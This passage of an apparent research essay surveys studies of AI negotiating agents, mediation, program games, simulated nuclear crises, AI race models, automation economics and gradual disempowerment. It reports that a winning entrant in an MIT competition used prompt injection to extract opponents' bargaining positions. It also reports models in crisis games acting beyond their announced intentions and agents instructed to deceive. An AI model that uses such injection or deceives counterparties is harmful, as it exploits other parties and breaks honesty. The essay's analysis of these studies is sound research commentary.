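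Hard bargaining can prevent a deal, however. In one game in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an agent presses for its preferred meeting time, which is worth 1 to it, while an acceptable compromise is worth 0.5 and no meeting 0. When the agent used persuasion on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet offered a time that suited both sides in 94 per cent of runs. The first agent usually held out, and 62 per cent of runs ended without a meeting. It earned about 0.2 on average, but would have earned about 0.47 by accepting every compromise. When it used coercion, 83 per cent of runs ended without a meeting. Sonnet had already offered the compromise, so easier communication would not have helped.

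Researchers also need to separate an agent's skill from its opponent's behaviour. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) does this by having 13 models bargain with simulated partners that make almost the same early offers to each model. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, still performed measurably differently as sellers than as buyers, so a single score for negotiating ability could mislead someone choosing a model to negotiate for them.

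### The MIT competition

The largest of these tests compared instructions instead of models. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition organised at MIT, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and each faced every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. In the final round, one scenario was about the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several issues, so the parties could increase their combined gain by trading concessions.

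Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals. In the two scenarios with several issues, this earned them more points overall than colder agents, even though they got fewer points per deal. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less joint value.

The agent that claimed the most for itself used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message to make another AI system misbehave. It tricked opponents into revealing their bargaining positions and then pressed them for better terms. Opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition. The agent with the best combined results planned in detail before each negotiation and guarded its plans against such tricks. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, the 93rd for its own share and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction, so an agent can do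 well for both itself and its partner.

Those percentiles rank the agent against other entrants, and even the best entrant may have been well short of the frontier. The agent also failed to reach a deal in 19 per cent of its negotiations. Warm instructions may have been better written in other ways too, so warmth may not have caused all of the difference. Agents had no memory of earlier encounters, so they could not recognise an agent that had cheated them before.

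Anthropic, by contrast, found that asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferred style in a short interview, while the MIT entrants had five days to refine detailed instructions for the final round.

### A game where almost any deal will do

A game's rules can determine in advance whether deals reach the frontier. Other researchers turned a widely used teaching exercise into a test for AI in which six parties negotiate five issues about a new seaside sports complex. There are 720 possible deals. A deal succeeds if at least five parties, including the two with a veto, get their minimum score.

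*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with ten models, ten times each. It also had a single agent choose a deal without hearing from anyone else. Working alone, GPT-4o Mini found a successful deal on its first attempt in nine of ten runs, compared with eight of ten when six agents negotiated. Ten runs are too few to show that working alone is better, but negotiation added little. The agent could guess most of what it needed from the rules, since a party called the Environmental League will presumably oppose damage to wildlife. The other agents also didn't really vote, because the software accepted any deal that gave them their minimum score.

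García and colleagues then counted how many of the acceptable deals were on the Pareto frontier.

| Version of the game | Acceptable deals | On the Pareto frontier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 77 | 62 | 81% |
| Game 1 | 57 | 47 | 82% |
| Game 2 | 66 | 50 | 76% |
| Game 3 | 89 | 34 | 38% |

In the base game, an agent that picked an acceptable deal at random would land on the frontier four times out of five, so reaching the frontier there is no sign of skill. In Game 3, most acceptable deals are off the frontier, so García and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that almost all acceptable deals are on it. This makes Game 3 a better test of whether agents can improve on a merely acceptable deal.

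### Why more choice led to worse purchases

Krier hopes that delegates will search through thousands of possible partners. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested a small version of this with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 simulated businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating, question the restaurants' agents, and place an order. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

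When the software gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. All of them also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a good offer.

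The best result for customers is not the same as the Pareto frontier. Suppose the dishes a customer wants cost $10 on average. The right meal is then worth $20 to her under the simulation's rules. If she pays $8, she gains $12 and the restaurant receives $8; if she pays $12, those amounts are reversed. The total is $20 either way, before the restaurant's costs. Waste occurs when an agent buys a meal that lacks something she asked for, because the simulation then counts it as worth nothing to her.

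Bansal and colleagues think the harm from extra choice may come from the limits of these agents and details of the design, in which case better search tools or models could remove it. For now, the harm is a reason to doubt that easier searching will automatically lead people to better partners.

### AI as a mediator

Unlike a delegate, a mediator should serve both sides. In the best-known experiment, a large British study in 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Participants first write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. The system puts forward a statement likely to win broad support, the participants criticise it, and the system writes a new one.

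*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, which also took account of dissenting views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided after the process, and that the revised statements won more approval than the first drafts. The first drafts weighted opinions by how many people held them, but the revised statements gave minority opinions extra weight.

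A 56 per cent preference for the AI's version still leaves a large minority who did not prefer it, so replacing the human mediator would not have been a Pareto improvement. The results also don't rule out another statement that some people would have liked more and nobody would have liked less. The more serious weakness is that people can agree to a statement without giving anything up; for example, two people can endorse a paragraph about fair taxation and still refuse to pay more tax.

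Consensus may also be the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the system is named, did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A statement everybody can accept may leave out what they disagree about, which could be the most important part for rivals trying to avoid a war.

Some later work tries to include more people. The Habermas Machine can combine many opinions quickly, but participants still have to read drafts and write replies, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but each representative would have to know what its owner wants, which is the same problem AI delegates face. It might also lose one of the main benefits of the original experiment, because people who don't take part in a discussion have less opportunity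 to change their minds.

### Repeated dilemmas and readable programs

Researchers have also tested language models in the program games described earlier, in which each side's program can read the other's. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first checked whether models understand such programs. They showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names that gave clues, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled all the names. Models had more trouble judging strategies that act partly at random.

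In one experiment, agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten runs, they had ten rounds in which to read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents wrote programs with feints and traps, but didn't score much better than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive relied heavily on countermeasures. Being able to read their opponent's code seems to have given honest players some protection.

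These games can distinguish efficient outcomes from merely stable ones, since each player scores 1 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. But an error rate of 12 to 16 per cent in judging a short program would be alarming in an arms treaty. In an earlier experiment that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite, transparent agents trained by trial and error did not settle into cooperation, so making programs readable may not be enough to produce it.

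When agents can't read each other's code, their habits matter more. In a 2025 study covering nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when others exploited them. Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected, while Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. A cooperative model can therefore help create joint gains with one partner but lose badly to another.

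*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate when they could, both in sharing network capacity and in a market where two firms decide how much to produce. It warns that the results depend on the instructions and the model. Cooperation that benefits both firms can hurt their customers. Suppose two firms produce at no cost, and the price is $12 minus their total output. If they compete, each produces 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. If they cooperate, each produces 3 units, the price rises to $6 and each earns $18. The firms gain $4 between them, but their customers lose $14. Agents may also cooperate against their own users' interests, as a seller's agent would if it readily gave in to a buyer's agent.

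### Simulated nuclear crises

Crisis simulations have produced much grimmer results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

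At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times a rule simulating accidents escalated GPT-5.2's chosen attack to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

The game offered the AI leaders no good compromise, so their behavior doesn't show that they would reject one. Payne compares the game's simultaneous choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but territory decided the winner, and any territory one side gained, the other lost. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent. The players could not enlarge the total or offer payment for a concession. Judged by territory, every division was on the Pareto frontier, so the models could not have found one that both preferred to another. In some scenarios,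 the models were also told that they had an opportunity that might not come again.

Payne's other findings are more worrying for anyone who hopes to predict a rival's AI. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won six out of eight. A government that had tested it only without a deadline would have been badly misled. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 70 per cent of its actions at the middle levels of escalation. Trust built through small agreements may therefore fail when the stakes rise. Threats also worked poorly, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

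Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and newer models may behave differently. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Escalation wasn't inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Earlier studies also found a tendency to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which all five models escalated at first, though peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. Payne cites another 2024 study, in which models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United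 States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to non-proliferation and arms control, where rivals can both gain.

### From laboratory games to real rivals

The negotiation experiments are most relevant to small, frequent deals, such as selling a bike or sharing a commute. They give some support to Krier's claim that AI can make such deals easy enough to be worth arranging, although the person with the better agent may get more of the benefit. They are much weaker evidence about governments, partly because experimenters usually tell an agent what each outcome is worth. A cabinet may not agree on what dominance or a disputed province is worth, and an agent given the wrong values could make a disastrous deal even if it bargained perfectly.

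The negotiation games also usually end when the parties agree. In Microsoft's market, the software then completes the payment, and in the sports complex game it counts the votes. Rival states would still face the commitment problem, and a model's ability to reach a deal is weak evidence that its owner will keep the deal.

People would also try harder to cheat if the stakes were higher. An entrant in the MIT competition got other agents to reveal their secrets while competing for little more than recognition and free training. An intelligence service could spend years looking for a similar weakness in a rival's negotiator. Governments would presumably check their agents far more carefully than Anthropic's volunteers did, and would not let the agents sign a treaty unsupervised. But if officials had to review every important exchange, they would lose much of the speed that makes AI negotiation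 attractive.

In a more informative experiment, experienced officials and their AI advisers would negotiate over how to divide a large joint gain. Each side would have private information about its own strength, and the balance of power would shift after they signed. The researchers would need to know the Pareto frontier in advance and let either side break the agreement.

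## Competition that prevents or wears away agreements

Rivals can miss an outcome they all prefer even if they never go to war and no negotiation breaks down, as in the prisoner's dilemma. AI competitors may be tempted to skip a safety test or replace one more employee, and the temptation usually grows with the number of competitors.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and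 a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by x. The two effects balance at

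s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose complete safety if this figure is 1 or more.

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Nobody gains from these cuts, because all five teams make them. Each still wins one time in five, and its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. If all five had chosen complete safety, each would have expected 0.2. But complete safety wouldn't last, because a team that alone cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to 25 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.225.

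The next table shows how the chance of disaster depends on what teams know. The percentages are new calculations from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, again with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
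| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger here because teams can see when cutting safety would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so at e = 1 a lead of 0.3 results in a safety level of only 0.3.

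Adding teams doesn't always make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These results complicate the case for openness between rivals. An inspector who reveals that a rival is only a month behind may cause both sides to drop their precautions. It would be safer to report only whether each side has taken the agreed precautions, which structured transparency might allow. The model leaves out this possibility, since its teams can't make agreements.

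### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. A number m sets how much a lead matters. If m is 1, a state whose score is 0.1 higher has a 52 per cent chance of winning, and if m is 50, the chance is 99 per cent. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

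Luck also changes how information affects danger. If capabilities are public, two states may learn that they are close, which makes them cut corners, or that they are far apart, which makes them compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is high. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Private knowledge, where each state knows only its own capability, is still never safer than neither state knowing anything.

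The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the late 1950s. The United States Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, so the Americans built theirs quickly. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But in 1957 the Americans learned from the Soviet satellite Sputnik that they were in a close race, and they sped up their own programme. These cases were chosen to explain the model, so they aren't a test of it.

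Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Splitting the same total budget among more firms increases the share spent on speed and the risk of catastrophe when the technology arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the technology is worth less than nothing to them on average. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes the technology safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above that threshold.

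There is weak experimental evidence that people behave somewhat as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants raced in pairs, and unsafe choices gave them faster progress but a growing risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. A later analysis of the same data found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind, but a new experiment is needed to confirm this. The setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, as in the earlier race model *To regulate or not* (2019), whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody.

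Teams may also take risks without meaning to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If five teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will do so. The article also predicts that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI.

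*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such officials would not be acting in their own interest, because they overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the dangers of haste, and make their opponents more likely to race too. If so, a rival's success would be much better for them than a disaster, which corresponds to low enmity (e) in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams and μ = 2, even an enmity of 0.5 leaves a 23 per cent risk of disaster when capabilities are public, so correcting the officials' beliefs would help but might not be enough.

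According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up if its rivals are only moderately hostile or the state isn't very capable. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that builds on this restraint, in which the weaker state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The bargain can be self-enforcing because a side that breaks it would lose what it gets from the other. When the rewards for being ahead are very high, however, its success depends on how far ahead the leader is.

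### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Competition can also prevent a better outcome even when nothing is dangerous and everyone knows the facts. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) study firms that replace workers with AI. The workers a firm lays off spend less, and some of the lost spending would have gone to the firm's rivals.

Suppose an industry has seven equal firms. A task costs 100 if a person does it and 30 if an AI does, so automating it saves 70. The worker who loses the job recovers 30 per cent of the lost income, from a new job or benefits, and so has 70 less than before. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 35. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses 5 and its rivals lose the other 30.

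Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest to 100 for the hardest. A firm acting alone automates as long as that cost is below 70 − 5, so it automates 65 per cent of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of 35 and stop at 35 per cent. In general, the difference between the two rates is

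ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k,

where ℓ is the loss of sales per automated task, N is the number of firms and k is how steeply the cost of fitting in AI rises. In this example ℓ is 35, N is 7 and k is 100, so the difference is 30 percentage points. With a very large number of firms, they would automate 70 per cent, twice the rate that is best for them as a group.

The parameter values come from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, and the profits and incomes in the table are new calculations from their formulas.

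| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Firms decide together | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Each firm decides alone | 65% | +1.6 | 54.5 |

Competition therefore costs the firms about three quarters of what they could have gained from AI, and costs workers even more. Foresight doesn't help, because a firm's best choice is to automate 65 per cent whatever its rivals do. Both firms and workers would be better off if the firms decided together. But compared with the situation before automation, even a joint decision isn't a Pareto improvement, because workers, who are most of the people in the industry, would lose about a quarter of their income.

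AI that produces more than a human worker widens the gap between the two rates. Each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by producing more, but if they all do this, none gains any customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that prices would fall too, so consumers could still be better off overall.

### Why the firms do not bargain their way out

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider and reject the idea that AI delegates like Krier's could solve the problem by negotiating a limit on automation at almost no cost. Delegates for a firm's workers could demand severance pay, which would make automation less attractive and replace some of the lost spending. But most of the harm that the firm ignores falls on the owners of rival firms, who aren't part of that negotiation.

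The firms could negotiate with each other instead. Suppose six of the seven agree to choose the rate that is best for the six. They automate 40 per cent of their tasks, while the seventh still automates 65 per cent. By the same formulas, each member's profit per task is 4.8 higher than without automation, and the outsider's is 9.1 higher. All seven do better than with no agreement, when each gains only 1.6. But the outsider also gains more than the 6.1 it would get by joining, and the members likewise have a reason to leave. On these figures, any group of more than three firms would keep losing members.

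A binding contract could stop members from leaving, but firms can refuse to sign it, like the residents near Krier's factory. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated. Automation is also hard to undo, so threatening to retaliate later is a weak deterrent. They conclude that the obstacle is incentives and "not transaction costs", although checking and enforcing a deal are transaction costs too. AI could lower these, for example by auditing payroll records without revealing them to rivals, but that would not give the seventh firm a reason to sign. Competition law might also forbid such an agreement.

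A government can achieve what the firms can't by taxing each automated task at 30, the harm that automating it does to a firm's rivals. Every firm then chooses to automate 35 per cent of its tasks. A tax on profits wouldn't work, because it takes the same share of a firm's profit at every level of automation and so leaves the most profitable level unchanged. If only one country taxed automation, though, firms might move the work abroad, and governments would then face the same problem as the firms.

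The result depends mainly on assuming that laid-off workers don't fully recover their income and that the owners who gain from automation spend less of their gains in the industry than workers would have. If workers found new jobs at the same pay, the gap would disappear. If the new jobs paid more, firms would automate too little, because each would ignore the extra customers it created for the others. In past waves of automation, displaced workers often lost earnings for years, though new kinds of work eventually appeared.

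The paper says that its model, which covers one industry and one period, probably understates the problem. That is far from certain, because money that leaves one industry may go to another, for instance when owners pay people to build data centres, and a government could replace the lost spending with payments to laid-off workers. The paper also acknowledges that layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough to test the model clearly. A clear test would be whether profits fall in industries where many competing firms automate at once. For now, the model explains well why knowing about a shared loss may not prevent it, but it is much weaker evidence that the loss is coming.

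### When institutions no longer need people

Competition may also wear away arrangements that already serve people well. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling or anyone seizing power, a process they named gradual disempowerment. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives both a reason, besides laws and elections, to treat people reasonably well. If AI systems do the work, much of that reason disappears, along with much of workers' bargaining power.

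Competition can displace human judgement through steps that each look sensible at the time. Suppose a bank lets AI decide who gets a loan because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Other banks follow to keep their costs down. Regulators can't check thousands of automated decisions an hour, so they start using AI too, and a minister who insists on reading the files herself only causes delays. None of these people wants to abolish human judgement, but anyone who restored it alone would fall behind.

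Kulveit and co-authors worry that if AI changes all institutions at once, people will find it harder to use one to correct another, for example by voting for a government that regulates companies. Companies that earn enormous profits with few workers can spend some of that money on lobbying, and AI-written news and entertainment can influence what voters want. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies may listen to them more than to its citizens.

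A series of Pareto improvements leaves nobody worse off, because no step in it does. So if people end up worse off, at least one step must have harmed them in a way they overlooked. The most likely harm is a loss of influence. A citizen who gets faster service from an automated ministry may also lose some of her power to object when the ministry treats her badly. Her AI delegate will overlook this loss too unless she has told it that such power matters to her.

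There are good reasons to doubt that the process must end badly. Governments already look after people who neither work nor fight, such as pensioners and small children, although pensioners vote and children have parents who do. Norway gets a lot of money from oil and still serves its citizens, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive for decades after they stop depending on most people's work, which is less reassuring for people who live under bad ones. The argument that the process must end badly is strongest if keeping people in charge puts countries at a serious disadvantage, so that they must either copy their rivals or lose influence to them.

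### Competitors that spend only on growth

The same reasoning applies to everything people value that doesn't help them compete. Suppose two groups start equally rich and each earns 10 per cent a year on its wealth. One reinvests all its earnings. The other spends a fifth of them on art, care for the elderly and other things that don't make it richer, so it grows at 8 per cent. After 100 years the first group is 6.3 times as rich as the second, and after 200 years it is 39 times as rich. The second group's share of their combined wealth falls from half to 14 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. If AI raised returns to 100 per cent a year, the first group would be 6.3 times as rich after about 17 years.

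Although its share has shrunk, the second group is about 2,200 times as rich at the end of the first century as it was at the start. If all it wants is a good life for its members, the smaller share is a problem only if the larger group can take what it has or outbid it for something scarce, such as land.

The second group could also keep pace with its rival by reinvesting everything now and leaving its other aims until later. But this works only if the competition eventually ends and the group still has the same aims when it does. After two centuries of pursuing only growth, its members might no longer care about anything else.

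Drexler and Ammann both hope that defence will leave people with a surplus for other ends. In the example, suppose the larger group spends 5 per cent of its income on weapons and defence costs the same as attack. After a century, the smaller group must spend 31 per cent of its income to match this, which leaves 69 per cent for everything else. After two centuries it would need 196 per cent, so it could no longer defend itself. If the difference in growth continues, a fixed advantage for the defender only delays the problem. For the surplus to last, defence has to keep getting cheaper compared with attack, or an agreement has to limit what the larger group spends on weapons.

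Ammann also suggests that a group's values may help it compete. People who are honest and respect one another can make deals more easily, and these deals may bring in more than the group spends on its other aims. If the second group spends a fifth of its earnings on those aims, it needs to earn at least 12.5 per cent a year to match its rival's growth of 10 per cent. If cooperation raised its earnings from 10 per cent to 13, it would grow at 10.4 per cent, faster than its rival.

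This is plausible, since trust has economic benefits. But the rival can try to copy the cooperation without the values behind it. If AI inspectors and binding contracts let people who don't trust each other cooperate just as well, honesty will no longer give anyone an advantage. Cooperation within a group also doesn't require kindness to outsiders, or to members who have nothing to offer. Ammann's reply is therefore strongest for values that make people better partners, and weaker for values such as protecting art and wilderness or caring for people who can't contribute.

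### Ending competition without creating a ruler

A lasting agreement could remove the pressure instead of helping people withstand it. Labour law is a modest example. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would eventually work 15 hours a week. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, notes that productivity has since risen about eightfold, but people typically still work two or three times as long as he predicted. Dasdan argues that competition keeps hours long, because a firm that uses higher productivity to shorten hours will fall behind one that uses it to expand.

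Yet yearly working hours in industrial countries fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, according to Dasdan. Many people may also have preferred higher pay to more free time. Dasdan cites research that attributes most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation, which unions had campaigned for. Governments can thus protect something people value from competition for decades, at least when they can enforce the rules on every firm in the country.

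An agreement between states must cover every competitor strong enough to undermine it, as in the example of the seventh firm. Even then, late detection and shifts in power remain problems. Companies' pledges to slow down have the same problems, and usually there is no one to enforce them.

Another option, which may seem easier, is to reduce the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that AI teams merge, and in the automation model a single firm would bear the whole loss of 35, so it would automate only as much as was good for it. But these models measure only safety or income, not what the last remaining competitor might do with its power. A merged AI project might take every precaution against accidents and still give its owners a decisive advantage over everyone else.

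A coalition that protects people from erosion by competition may also expose them to domination, the other danger that Ammann wants to avoid. Suppose seven equally strong states agree to limit their AI projects, and any six can force the seventh to comply. Although no single state rules the others, six states that can enforce the limit can also rob the seventh, and whoever gains control of their shared inspectors and weapons could dominate all seven. If six states are too weak to rob the seventh, they may also be too weak to stop it from breaking the agreement.

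The danger is smaller if the agreement covers only a few things. States that want to limit attack weapons or very large training runs need inspectors and penalties only for those activities, and members can keep their own defences in case the coalition turns on them. A coalition that wanted to stop any group from ever outgrowing another would have to control how much everyone invests and what they spend the rest on. That would require something close to a world government with lasting power over ordinary life. Being outgrown does a group little harm as long as it can afford to defend itself, so the narrower agreement looks like the better choice while that remains true.

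## Who is included and how the gains are divided

Two states can be secure from each other and keep all their promises while most of their people end up worse off. Drexler's claim is about nearly everyone, so it also depends on how the parties to a bargain divide the gains and how the bargain affects people who took no part in it.

### Winners who could pay and winners who do

Suppose a society has 90 workers who earn 8 each and 10 owners of land, buildings and machines who receive 28 each. AI then raises total income tenfold, but machines take over most of the work and wages fall by half.

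| | Each worker | Each owner | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 28 | 1,000 |
| After AI, no compensation | 4 | 964 | 10,000 |
| After AI, workers compensated | 8 | 928 | 10,000 |
| After AI, everyone gains tenfold | 80 | 280 | 10,000 |

Without compensation, nine people out of ten lose half their income even though the economy has grown tenfold. The owners could restore every worker's old income by giving up less than 4 per cent of their new income, and each owner would still have 33 times as much as before.

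In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, whether or not they do. Tenfold growth passes that test even if the owners pay nothing. But unless the owners do pay, a worker whose income has fallen from 8 to 4 is worse off, and the change is not a Pareto improvement. A forecast of enormous growth is therefore good evidence that a broadly preferred outcome is possible, but weak evidence that it will happen.

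Compensation costs so little here because it only has to prevent losses. For everyone to gain tenfold, the owners would have to give up 71 per cent of their new income.

### Why bargaining keeps unequal starting positions

Workers may not get even the smaller payment by bargaining. If the owners can install the machines without the workers' consent, each worker gets 4 if talks fail. The owners might offer 5 in return for an end to strikes. Both sides prefer this to no deal, but each worker is still 3 poorer than before AI.

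Efficient bargaining also does little to even out wealth. Suppose A has 90, B has 10 and C has nothing. If A and B gain 20 by working together and split it equally, A ends up with 100 and B with 20. C has nothing they need and so gets none of the gain, but the result is still on the Pareto frontier.

Workers would do better to bargain before the machines arrive, while a strike still costs the owners something.

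Ammann accepts that the rich usually gain more from trade, but thinks this may be tolerable if everyone's wealth grows quickly and reliably. In her example, Alice starts with twice as much wealth as Bob, and both double their wealth every year, so Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier.

This is a good answer for Alice and Bob, and it also works for much larger gaps if growth is fast enough. Someone with $1,000 needs about 20 doublings to reach $1 billion, which would take 20 years if wealth doubled annually but about 400 years at growth of 3.5 per cent a year.

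The answer fails for people who own nothing, because doubling their wealth would still leave them with nothing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making or running AI.

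People with small savings may also have to spend what their savings earn. Someone who has $10,000, earns 100 per cent a year on it and needs $10,000 a year to live will never get richer. If Bob's wealth grows by 50 per cent a year while Alice's doubles, after a decade he is about five years behind her and she has 35 times as much.

### What happens to people who live by their work

Most people with little property have their labour to sell, and until now the accumulation of capital has made that labour more valuable. A worker can use only so many hammers, so when owners buy more, each hammer earns less and workers can ask for higher wages. Trammell and Patel argue that this will end once robots can use the hammers. Owners could then keep adding machines without needing more people, and almost all income would eventually go to them.

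Trammell and Patel expect full automation to lead to extreme inequality. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63. As an illustration, Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient could settle at 0.95 after full automation, or keep rising if the rich save more and get better returns. Poor countries would also suffer. They have been able to catch up by importing equipment for underused workers, but in a fully automated economy their incomes would depend mainly on the capital they started with.

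Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but doubts that it will approach 100 per cent. That would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task, or capital that grows faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing that fast only if new machines remain profitable however many there are. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year, partly because better ones appear, and savers want a return of 3 per cent, every new machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year. Shortages of land or energy could eventually prevent this. According to Albrecht, Krier reached a similar conclusion.

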